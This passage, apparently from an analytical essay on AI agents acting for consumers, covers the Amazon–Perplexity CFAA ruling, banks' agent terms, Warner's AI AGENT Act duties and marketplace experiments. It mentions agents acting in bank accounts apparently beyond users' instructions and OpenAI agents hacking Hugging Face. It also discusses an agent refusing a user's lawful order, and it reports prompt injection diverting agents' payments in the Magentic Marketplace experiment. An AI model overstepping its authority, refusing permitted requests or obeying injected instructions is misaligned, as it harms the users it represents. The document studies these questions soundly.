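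The distinction between tools and persons settles less than it seems to, because the statute could still reach a company that uses software to enter a website. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a definition in the opinion under which "whoever" includes companies. The court decided the case on its judgment that the user, not Perplexity, was operating the tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) filed a brief supporting Perplexity, and the court praised its description of the system as the clearest. EFF reads the opinion as finding that Perplexity's instructions did not give the company the kind of control that would count as access. That finding is debatable, because Perplexity's servers determine each step. But the user starts the task, the account is hers, and her own browser makes every request.

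The judges also had reason to resolve doubts in Perplexity's favour because people can go to prison under the CFAA, and under the rule of lenity courts read ambiguous criminal statutes against liability. If Perplexity's access were illegal, the users who helped it get in could face criminal charges, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress had wanted that.

The judges did not overrule *Power Ventures*, but said it had mostly concerned authorisation and had covered access only briefly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the facts also differed, because Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. The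 Assistant does more than that extension did, but in both cases the maker's servers did not contact the website's.

An agent's legality may therefore depend on whether it connects to a website from the user's computer or its maker's. Suppose two agents buy the same headphones for the same user with the same login. One works through the browser on her laptop. The other runs on its maker's servers and can shop while the laptop is shut. The first looks like Comet and the second looks more like Power Ventures, although she authorised both in the same way and has no reason to care which computer sends the request. Wilson Sonsini now advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. It makes sense for an anti-hacking law to consider whose computer accessed a site, but that is a poor way to decide who may represent a shopper.

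The opinion covers only the meaning of "access" on the evidence before the court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including under tort law. Cooley adds that the result could change if an agent acted with less supervision or if the company had more control over it. The appeal concerned a temporary order, so the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win.

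Amazon petitioned for a rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw. The Ninth Circuit denied the petition on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

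At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026). By 1 December the court had cut parts of the complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The August ruling concerned a browser that makes every request from the user's machine, so these claims may depend on whether the mobile version works the same way.

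### Amazon's reasons for refusing agents

Amazon's best argument is that agents should identify themselves. In September 2026 it also blocked Muse, a new personal AI agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. An Amazon spokesperson said that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' choice of whether to take part, and gave the example of food-delivery apps and the restaurants they order from.

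A shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can set suitable limits and investigate mistakes. But National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that an agent that logs in with a customer's password has all her permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did. Without that record, if she disputes a purchase, neither she nor the shop may be able to show whether she or the software made it.

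But a platform can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. Amazon wanted the user-agent string so that it could block the Assistant, which gave Perplexity a strong reason not to send one. Makers will probably identify their agents only if platforms would still have to let them in, for instance under a statutory right of access like the one the AI AGENT Act would create.

Amazon's expert described security risks but could not fully replicate them, according to HaystackID, and the judges found the evidence limited. That does not mean agents are safe. In *Agentic AI*, the law firm Bristows wonders whether the judges would have taken a different view if the hearing had come after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods and works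 from secure storage. Even if Meta is right, an agent with access to a shopping account is a target for prompt injection, in which a fraudster places instructions where the agent will read them and mistake them for its user's.

Amazon also wants control over how its store presents products. It says agents bypass its personalisation and show people items without regard to their shopping history. In the Perplexity case, it argued the Assistant might not find a customer the best product or price. The judges considered this harm abstract and expected customers to blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

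Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse shopping agents. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and advertisers pay for shoppers to see their listings. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. An agent that skips sponsored listings could serve the shopper better and earn Amazon less, though the *CAVEAT* experiment found that agents do not reliably skip them. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' websites, so the principle Amazon defends would entitle those companies to turn it away.

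Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. In comments below the article, he accepts that websites need the power to keep out attackers and that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly. But he expects websites to claim more power than they need. If every site could set legally binding conditions on entry, people would risk serious liability by visiting one without checking its rules.

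A refusal matters less to a user who has alternatives. If only Amazon refuses her agent, she can buy headphones elsewhere or spend ten minutes on Amazon herself. She loses more if most of the businesses she uses refuse it. Kohl's blocks outside agents, and United Airlines stopped unauthorised ones from booking flights ahead of the Christmas season, according to The Blaze (2026). An agent that cannot book with the main airline at a traveller's airport is much less useful to her.

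### Access without loyalty

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, called the decision "a win for user control". It is a win for users' control over whether the Assistant can enter the store, but it does not make the Assistant more loyal to them once it is there.

If the Assistant is only a tool, the user is doing the shopping and nobody represents her. Agency law would instead look for a representative who owes her duties, most plausibly the company behind the software. The Ninth Circuit did not have to consider this, because who accessed a computer is a separate question from who owes the user loyalty. A company can stay off Amazon's servers and still choose which headphones the user gets. If Perplexity chose a pair because the seller had paid the company, the August ruling would give the user no grounds for complaint, though nobody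 has accused Perplexity of this.

Perplexity's defence is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a fiduciary. It argued that the Assistant's actions count as the user's because the user directed them. A fiduciary duty governs discretion, so the more decisions a company can attribute to the user, the weaker the case for imposing the duty. But a user who asks for "wireless headphones under $100" directs the shopping and leaves the software to choose the product. A later court could therefore hold, without contradiction, that the user accessed Amazon's site and that Perplexity chose the headphones.

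Amazon may also hold the user responsible. The judges said in a footnote that their decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents address customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not companies like Perplexity. Any breach would therefore be the customer's. When Amazon blocked Muse, it told users in a pop-up that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

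A criminal case against such a customer seems unlikely, since IAPP reads *Van Buren* as holding that a breach of terms is not enough to violate the CFAA. Contract claims can still be costly. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit found that hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA by collecting public data from LinkedIn. A district court later held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon would gain little by suing ordinary shoppers, but it could suspend their accounts.

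### Banks' terms on AI agents

American banks have been more explicit about who bears the cost of an agent's mistakes. Between 13 and 20 October 2026, several of them announced restrictions on outside agents that log in with customers' credentials. The National Law Review attributes these restrictions to the launch of Muse. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said "You don't want rogue agents", according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. The brokerage Charles Schwab said that ten to twenty times a week it was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to move clients' money.

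| Bank | May an outside agent log in and make transactions? | Who is responsible under the bank's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer, from 1 January 2027 |
| Citigroup | No | The customer |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, but the bank may limit or end access at any time | The customer, from 24 November 2026 |
| PNC | Only if the bank specifically permits it | The customer |

The table draws on the National Law Review, TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. JPMorgan forbids outside agents, but if one accesses an account anyway, the bank treats its instructions as the customer's own.

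Wells Fargo's terms are the most detailed. They state that customers use AI agents "at your own risk", treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. If a customer tells her agent to pay a $240 electricity bill and it pays $2,400, she has authorised the whole amount under these terms. TechRadar reports that Citigroup's terms leave customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

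She would be better protected if a human assistant had made the same mistake. Even if his apparent authority bound her to the payment, she could recover the money from him for breaching his duty of care. With an AI agent, she would have to claim against the company that provides it. No court has settled whether that company owes her a representative's duties, and its terms may exclude them.

Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, which may protect customers against some unauthorised electronic transfers. A dispute could depend on whether a customer who gave an agent her password authorised only the payment she asked for or everything the agent then did. Hill's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (2026) reports that lawyers expect agents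 to test the limits of these protections. Until courts decide, the terms leave customers in a weak position when they ask for a refund.

Banks have good reasons for caution. Business Today relays an Axios report that some agents tried to act in users' accounts, apparently independently of the users' instructions. But banks also make money from customers' inattention. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings out of current accounts, which pay about 0.1%, into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would then earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. An agent that moved her savings would be doing what a loyal representative should, but the rule that stops a hacked agent from emptying her account would also stop this transfer.

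Most banks that block agents still let outside services read account data through approved connections, but not move money. This protects customers from the worst errors and lets an agent advise them, though they have to carry out the advice themselves. David Sacks, a technology investor quoted by The Blaze, considers read-only access a sensible interim step but thinks banks should go on to support agents that act at a customer's direction. He points to American Express, whose customers can grant, limit and revoke Muse's access through an authorised connection.

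Such a connection would fix several faults of password sharing. The bank would know which agent it was dealing with and could enforce a spending limit. A customer who dismissed the agent could also be sure that the bank knew. The National Law Review warns that if customers can revoke an agent's access only by notifying the bank, the bank must be able to act on the notice.

The rules on who can use these connections are still unsettled. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, adopted a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with consumers and the third parties they authorise. A federal court blocked the bureau from enforcing it, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau is now reconsidering the rule, including who counts as a consumer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for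 access. In the meantime, each bank can choose which agents to accept, and customers whose agents it doesn't accept must do their banking themselves.

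## The AI AGENT Act and a legal right to appoint a software representative

American shops and banks can still largely decide for themselves which AI agents to admit. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wants to take that decision away from the biggest of them. His bill would give people a right to appoint software as their representative on large online platforms, and would impose duties on the software that its users could not sign away. Warner's office published a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, on 29 June 2026. (AGENT stands for Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer.)

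Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The introduced version is 25 pages long, like the draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main provisions in it, although some clauses may differ.

The bill seems unlikely to pass soon. In September Warner told Reuters, in *'I'm not a doomer'*, that Congress could probably agree only on "a set of safety protocols" in the short term, which this bill is not. If it has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it.

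### How the appointment would work

The June draft calls the representative a custodial user agent. This is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform for her, in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". Suppose a shopper wants an agent from a small company to buy household goods at a shop with 60 million American customers. The appointment would take four steps:

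1. The company registers with the FTC, which may let it simply attest that it complies. The FTC or an independent certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. The shopper designates the agent and limits what it may do. She might let it buy groceries but not change her delivery address. FTC rules would ensure that the shop can verify her request.
3. The agent enters through an interface that the shop must maintain for outside agents, and manages her purchases and settings there "on the same terms as a user".
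4. If she changes her mind, she revokes the appointment by a simple method that also notifies the shop, which may then shut the agent out.

The last step would improve on the common law, under which a careful principal has to tell third parties herself that she has dismissed her representative. The first step is weaker, because an agent could apparently start work months before anyone had examined it. Warner's office, in *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, presents registration as a defence against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as the quiz app that harvested Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A register based on self-attestation would reveal who made such an app, but might not stop it in its first six months.

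Under the phrase "on the same terms as a user", the shop could not hide products from the agent that it shows to the shopper, and the agent would get no access that she lacks. The draft adds that these are the terms "as rendered by" the platform. A shop could therefore argue that the agent must accept the page as displayed, including sponsored listings like those that swayed a model's purchases in the *CAVEAT* experiment.

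A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The draft covers social media, shops, personal finance and AI services, so an agent could also manage someone's account with a rival AI company. A regional bank and most hotels' own websites would fall below the threshold. A traveller's agent could therefore insist on access to a very large booking site but not to most hotels' own sites.

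Large platforms could still refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud or if the customer had withdrawn consent. They could also set privacy and security standards, which they would have to file with the FTC for publication. A platform that turned an agent away under these standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or lacked support.

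Amazon would then have to defend to a regulator its security objections to agents like Perplexity's. But a platform could block the agent during those 14 days, and a successful appeal in January would do little for a user whose agent lost access two weeks before Christmas.

The draft is meant to stop platforms from refusing agents indirectly. A platform could charge for heavy use, such as an agent checking a price thousands of times an hour, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. It could not redesign its interface to frustrate outside agents. If it offered its own agent, it would have to give competing agents functionally equivalent access.

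### The ACCESS Act and the case for independent agents

Warner had proposed something similar before AI agents existed. He has introduced versions of the ACCESS Act since 2019, and Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also support the latest, the *Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching Act of 2025*. In a June release, Warner's office (2026) says the ACCESS Act anticipated consumer agents because it would let users name a trusted third party to manage their privacy and account settings on social media. The act would also let users take their data to a competing service. According to PolicyRisk's *ACCESS Act of 2025*, it would cover platforms with more than 100 million monthly American users, twice the threshold in the AI AGENT Act. The newer bill extends this kind of delegation from settings to purchases and bank accounts.

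The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares the bill with the Federal Communications Commission's Carterfone decision of 1968, which made monopoly telephone companies let customers attach their own devices to the network. Choosing their own telephones gave customers some independence from the company that owned the line. Goodman also cites later proposals by the writer Mike Masnick and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama to let social media users choose their own filters. Congress adopted neither these proposals nor the ACCESS Act.

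The argument for independent agents is that a shop which supplies a customer's agent controls both sides of the sale. A shop that only ranks its own products can influence what she sees, but she still has to choose. Goodman calls an agent supplied by the shop a double agent. She cites the legal scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, who argue that a tool which decides what to show, which sellers to favour and when to buy has become part of the market's infrastructure and gives its owner a new kind of power. An agent from another company could look for better prices elsewhere and ignore designs meant to trick people into buying.

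Warner's bill combines competition with a duty of loyalty. Competition alone would not make these agents loyal, because a company that has no stake in the shop can still take money from it, and if the law only imposed a duty of loyalty, users would depend on a regulator to catch each breach. Under the bill, a user who suspects her agent of disloyalty can replace it without leaving the platform, and the replacement owes her the same duties. The bill would also cover the platforms' own agents. On Goodman's reading, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served the shopper who chose it. That seems right when Alexa buys things for her, but much of the steering happens through recommendations, and a shop's chatbot that only recommends products may not count as acting on her behalf.

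An agent that is independent of the shop may still belong to a very large company. Any registered company, including OpenAI and Meta, could use the bill's right of access, though Warner's office, in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), expects the bill to let start-ups compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. The bill would limit what Meta gained, because Meta's agent could not use a shopper's purchases to target advertising.

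### What the agent would owe its user

Warner's office describes the agent's obligations as a duty of loyalty and as "fiduciary-like". The draft uses neither "loyalty" nor "fiduciary", so a court might not read all of fiduciary law into it. The court's reading would depend largely on the wording of the separate duties.

The first rule bars self-dealing. An agent may not act in a way that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Software gains nothing from a sale, so the clause makes sense only if it covers the company behind the agent. On that reading, it would forbid the $450 purchase in Riedl and Desai's example.

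But the clause would allow a commission on a purchase that was the best one for the user. Warner's office accepts this, and lists affiliate links, which pay whoever refers a customer, as a possible source of income. The draft does not expressly require the company to disclose the commission, whereas a human representative could keep it only with the principal's informed consent. The draft is stricter than agency law when a purchase loses the user money, because her consent cannot excuse it, but more lenient when it does not.

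Two further clauses forbid the agent from causing "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user" and from acting against her "directions or reasonable expectations". The reference to expectations helps the user when her instruction is vague. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that produces a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The agent followed her instruction, but she could reasonably have expected it to ask before spending that much.

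The same clause makes substituted judgment risky for providers. The traveller would probably have chosen the courtyard hotel, but it exceeds her price limit, so booking it would go against her directions. The station hotel follows her directions but may not meet her reasonable expectations if she has always avoided noisy rooms. The draft does not rank directions and expectations, so a careful provider would have the agent ask her.

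The limits on data are among the strictest provisions. An agent may collect and use personal data only as reasonably necessary for the service the user has delegated, and may not sell it or use it for advertising, behavioural profiling or any other secondary commercial purpose. The proposal from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI would allow some of these uses with the user's informed consent.

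Warner's office says that contextual advertising, which does not rely on tracking people's behaviour, would remain possible, but the draft gives little support for this. If a shopper asks her agent for running shoes and it shows her an advertisement for socks, someone has used her request to choose the advertisement. Her request is information linked to her, and the ban on using such information for advertising has no exception for the current conversation. The FTC would have to settle in its regulations whether such advertising is allowed.

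The agent must also act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. This standard is hard to interpret for software that can read four hundred listings in the time a person reads one. A prudent person might stop after twenty, but a user could fairly complain if her agent did the same.

The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. The draft does not require these records to include the options the agent passed over or its reasons, which a user would need to detect steering. Goodman would also want records of an agent's goals and reasoning, but notes that reliable explanations of these are not yet available.

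Finally, an agent may not pass on its authority to another company's agent or AI system unless the user has given express, specific consent that she can withdraw. The recipient then owes her the same duties. This would stop a shopping agent from handing a purchase to a payment agent without asking her. It may also reach further than Warner intended, because many companies build their products on models that another company runs. If sending a user's task to such a model transfers authority, the model's developer would owe her all these duties too, including loyalty, which is hard to justify under Lange's theory of undertakings.

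### A user who orders something harmful

Suppose an adult tells her agent to order her usual nicotine vape refills, which are legal where she lives. Damage to her health is reasonably foreseeable, so the harm clause seems to forbid the purchase. The directions clause forbids the agent from managing her shopping against her instructions, so it seems to forbid leaving the refills out of her order. She can't resolve the conflict by saying she knows the risks, because under the draft no form of consent can waive or limit the duties.

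A provider worried about the FTC would probably refuse to place the order. It could argue that an agent that does nothing has not managed anything, whereas one that places the order has clearly acted. Refusing would therefore be safer for the company, even if most customers would rather have their refills.

The paternalism objection is stronger here than it was for the traveller's hotel. A human assistant who refuses to buy cigarettes for his employer may have a conscience, and the employer can hire someone else. An agent that refuses because of the harm clause has no conscience to respect, and changing agents might not help because every other registered agent would owe the same duty. The user could still buy the refills herself in a few minutes, so the refusal is an inconvenience rather than a ban. The inconvenience would grow if more shops designed their sites for agents.

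The same reasoning would affect many ordinary choices, because a rule against "any" foreseeable harm has no obvious limit. A user might order whisky, ask for the cheapest flight despite a miserable overnight connection, or move her savings into shares that could lose a third of their value. Each choice has a foreseeable downside that she may think worth accepting.

The clause has better readings. It forbids conduct that "will" result in harm, and one order of refills may not meet that test. A court could also decide that the clause covers only harm from how the agent does its job, such as buying counterfeit refills or paying twice, and not harm from the user's own decision. This reading would remove most of the conflict and better fits the idea of a representative. But the draft's wording doesn't require it, and the directions clause already covers many of the same mistakes.

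Defenders of a protective duty can reply that an agent can advise a user without overruling her. If the manufacturer has recalled the vape, a prudent representative would tell her before ordering it. This warning would not conflict with her directions, because she could still tell the agent to go ahead, now with better information. The duty of care could support this kind of advice even without the harm clause.

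But advice respects her choice only if she can end it. An agent that raises the subject with every order, puts nicotine gum at the top of the list and asks her to confirm three times is wearing her down. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed how far a chatbot can shift people's choices while making up almost nothing, and the same techniques would work for a company that thought it was protecting its users' health. She should be able to stop the warnings by telling the agent once that she has heard them.

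The case changes if she told the agent in January that she was giving up nicotine and that it should refuse to order any, and then asks for refills in March. Refusing would then follow one of her own directions, and on Frankfurt's account of autonomy the January instruction may reflect the desire she wants to act on. But the agent cannot determine whether she has weakened or changed her mind. It could remind her of what she said and impose a delay that she had chosen in advance. This would respect her earlier resolution while leaving her free to abandon it. The draft doesn't specify which direction prevails when a user has given two that conflict.

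The draft's definition of a provider also covers a person who runs an agent only for herself, so she would have to register with the FTC before her program could use a platform's interface. Read literally, the draft would also make her program owe her duties that she could not waive. If it ordered her vape refills, she could be responsible for a breach of federal law against herself. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but the definition shows that the drafters had companies in mind when they wrote the duties.

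### Whether a duty of loyalty should be waivable

Unlike agency law, Warner's draft does not let a user consent to a conflict of interest. Providers may not waive, limit or modify their duties through a contract, terms of service or any form of user consent. Anyone judging a user's reasonable expectations must also ignore terms of service that are inconsistent with those duties. For example, a company could not promise on its website to find a traveller the best room and then deny in its terms of service that it acts for the traveller.

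Without the rule, users could waive the duty of loyalty with a click. Most companies would ask for that click at sign-up, and most people would give it. Common law protection would then remain mainly for people who read the terms and have another agent to turn to.

A ban on waivers also rules out some bargains that informed people might want. Suppose one agent costs $10 a month and always chooses the best product. Another is free but favours its partners, and its choices cost a typical user $3 a month. The free agent would save her $7 a month. An adult who understood this could reasonably choose the free agent, but the draft would forbid the company to offer it.

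The example assumes she knows the $3 figure, which she normally would not. The provider could estimate it from millions of purchases, but would have little reason to publish it and could raise it later without telling her. A regulator could require the company to measure and report the cost, which would make such bargains easier to defend. Until somebody can measure it reliably, the ban takes away a choice that few users can make well.

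The answer also depends on which duty someone wants to waive. Companies write waivers of the rule against self-dealing and of the limits on data because those waivers mostly help the company, so forbidding them protects the user's control over her representative. But forbidding a waiver of the harm clause limits her control, because that waiver mostly helps a user who wants to do something risky, and the company may well prefer that she didn't have it. The draft treats all the duties alike. It would protect autonomy better if it kept the ban on waivers for self-dealing and data, but let a user's clear and informed instruction settle what counts as harm to her.

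### What the bill leaves unsettled

Much of the technology the draft relies on does not exist yet. Goodman lists trustworthy records of what agents did and why, a reliable way to cut off an agent, and better security. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. Goodman does not think these problems rule out the proposal, since Congress could fund and require the development of standards and independent audits.

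The draft's timetable is ambitious. Platforms would have to share their interface documentation with competing providers within 120 days of enactment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify or write the technical standards, so platforms might have to describe their interfaces two months before they knew which standards to follow. The act would take effect after a year even if the FTC had not finished its regulations.

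Better records would still leave some self-dealing hard to prove. A shopper may care about price, quality, status and ethics at once, and her agent has to infer how she weighs them. Goodman points out that an honest mistake in this inference may be hard to tell from self-dealing. If the agent buys a more expensive brand from a partner company, the provider can say it thought she valued quality, and her past purchases will often include some evidence for this.

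The draft bill has no rule on whether the consumer, the seller, the platform or the provider pays when an agent exceeds its authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes, but the group's task does not mention consumers. A customer whose agent pays $2,400 on a $240 bill could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right of her own to sue. A bank could argue that its terms, which treat the payment as authorised, still applied.

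The enforcement provisions suit repeated misconduct, such as widespread steering, better than single mistakes. Providers would have to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and the FTC could hold them responsible for a pattern of violations, counting each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine. An agent that overcharged 100,000 people by $2 each could therefore expose its provider to a large penalty, even though no single customer would think $2 worth a lawsuit. The provisions would do little for someone who lost $2,160 through an isolated error.

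Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with websites as if they were the user. Perplexity's Comet works this way, and the Ninth Circuit's August ruling left Perplexity free to continue for now. Such an agent might owe its user no duties under the draft, because the duties apply to custodial user agents, which by definition must act transparently. Software that conceals its identity arguably does not meet that definition.

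Companies could then register, accept the duties and gain a right to enter. Or they could work through browsers, keep the income from steering and risk having shops block them. Many would register only if guaranteed access were worth more to them than that income. A simpler definition, covering any software that acts for a user on a large platform, would impose the duties on both groups.

Platforms' best argument against the bill is security. A duty to admit outside agents gives attackers more ways in, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection. Sellers will also write their pages to appeal to agents, and it will be hard to distinguish legitimate persuasion from interference. Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI reported that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he cited the attack in support of his AI proposals.

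Still, registered access would have the same advantages over password sharing as the authorised connections some banks offer. A hijacked grocery agent could waste the shopper's money on groceries but could not change her delivery address. The bill would probably make each agent safer but also increase the number of agents that platforms have to monitor.

Goodman also raises a political risk. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which makes the FTC less independent of the White House. Under the draft, the FTC would decide which companies may supply representatives and could deregister them. An administration that disliked a company could pressure the commission to deregister it, and the company's users would lose their representatives on every large platform at once.

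### The European Union's approach

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already requires the biggest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give other companies' services the access they need to work with the platforms' own. Goodman sees Warner's interface requirement as taking the same approach.

The DMA is mainly a competition law, and its interoperability rules are meant to make different companies' hardware and software work together. They do not require an AI agent to be loyal to its user or forbid it from taking a seller's money. Warner's bill would regulate both sides, requiring an agent to accept duties to its user in return for access.

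European experience also suggests access would be hard to enforce. Goodman reports that the DMA's interoperability rules have been difficult to apply to Meta and Apple. A platform that must build an interface for its competitors knows far more about the system than the regulator does, and can cite security, cost or technical difficulty at each stage. The FTC would face the same disputes with every shop, bank and social network above Warner's threshold.

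## Experiments with agents that buy and bargain for people

Warner's bill would stop a shopping agent from favouring a seller that pays the company behind it, but would not make the agent good at shopping. In the experiments with sponsored flights and books, researchers told models to promote certain sellers. Other researchers have measured how well an agent does when its only instruction is to serve the person it represents.

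### A simulated restaurant market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by people at Microsoft, describes a simulated market where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In one version, 100 customers and 300 Mexican restaurants each had an agent. A second version used contractors. A customer might ask for crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages restaurants to ask what they have, receives priced offers and pays for one.

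The researchers told the customers' agents to meet every requirement at the lowest price, and scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $11 on average, the value is $22, so a customer whose agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. If her agent pays $8 at a restaurant without the live music she required, she loses $8.

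When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, whatever its amenities.

In this market, more options made the results worse, although one argument for delegation is that software can consider far more options than a person can. When the first search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on a minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

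Agents' tendency to accept early offers may partly explain this. In a separate test with three competing offers, agents chose the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 chose the first offer least often, but in the contractor market it still took the first 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Taking the first offer does no harm if all three are equally good, but it harms the user when a better one would have arrived a moment later. It also gives restaurants more reason to reply quickly than to cook well or charge less.

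Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. One restaurant claimed a Michelin listing, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at its competitors. Others tried prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did not, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

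Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes, not misaligned incentives. In legal terms, these agents would fail in their duty of care rather than their duty of loyalty, though a customer who gets a poor meal at a high price may not be able to tell which duty was breached.

### How the page affects the choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how agents choose. They built ACES, a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash saw a screenshot and had to buy one product that would suit a typical person. They tested eight kinds of product, including staplers and toothpaste, and generated 500 versions of the page for each. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges to measure each factor's effect separately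 from product quality.

They fitted a standard model of choice to the results. It gives each product a score:

score = position + badges − a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The chance that the agent buys a product is e^score for that product divided by the sum of e^score for all eight. Suppose a stapler in the bottom row has a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving it to the top row adds 1.224 to its score, which multiplies the odds by e^1.224, or 3.4. The odds are then 3.4 to 9, or a 27% chance.

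The table shows the same calculation for other changes. Each figure is a product's new chance of being bought if its original chance was 10%.

| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Moved from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24% | 20% | 43% |
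| "Sponsored" badge added | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three models favoured cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible shopper would. But with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price and keep the same chance of a sale. The shopper would then pay more because of where a stapler appeared on the page, which doesn't benefit her.

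The shop decides that layout and awards the "Overall Pick" badge, which had a large effect on all three models. A shop could therefore steer an outside agent without paying the agent's maker or breaking into its software. A "Sponsored" badge made the agents only slightly less likely to choose a product. If an advertiser paid to move the stapler to the top row and it was labeled "Sponsored", the chance of Claude Sonnet 4 choosing it would still rise from 10% to about 25%.

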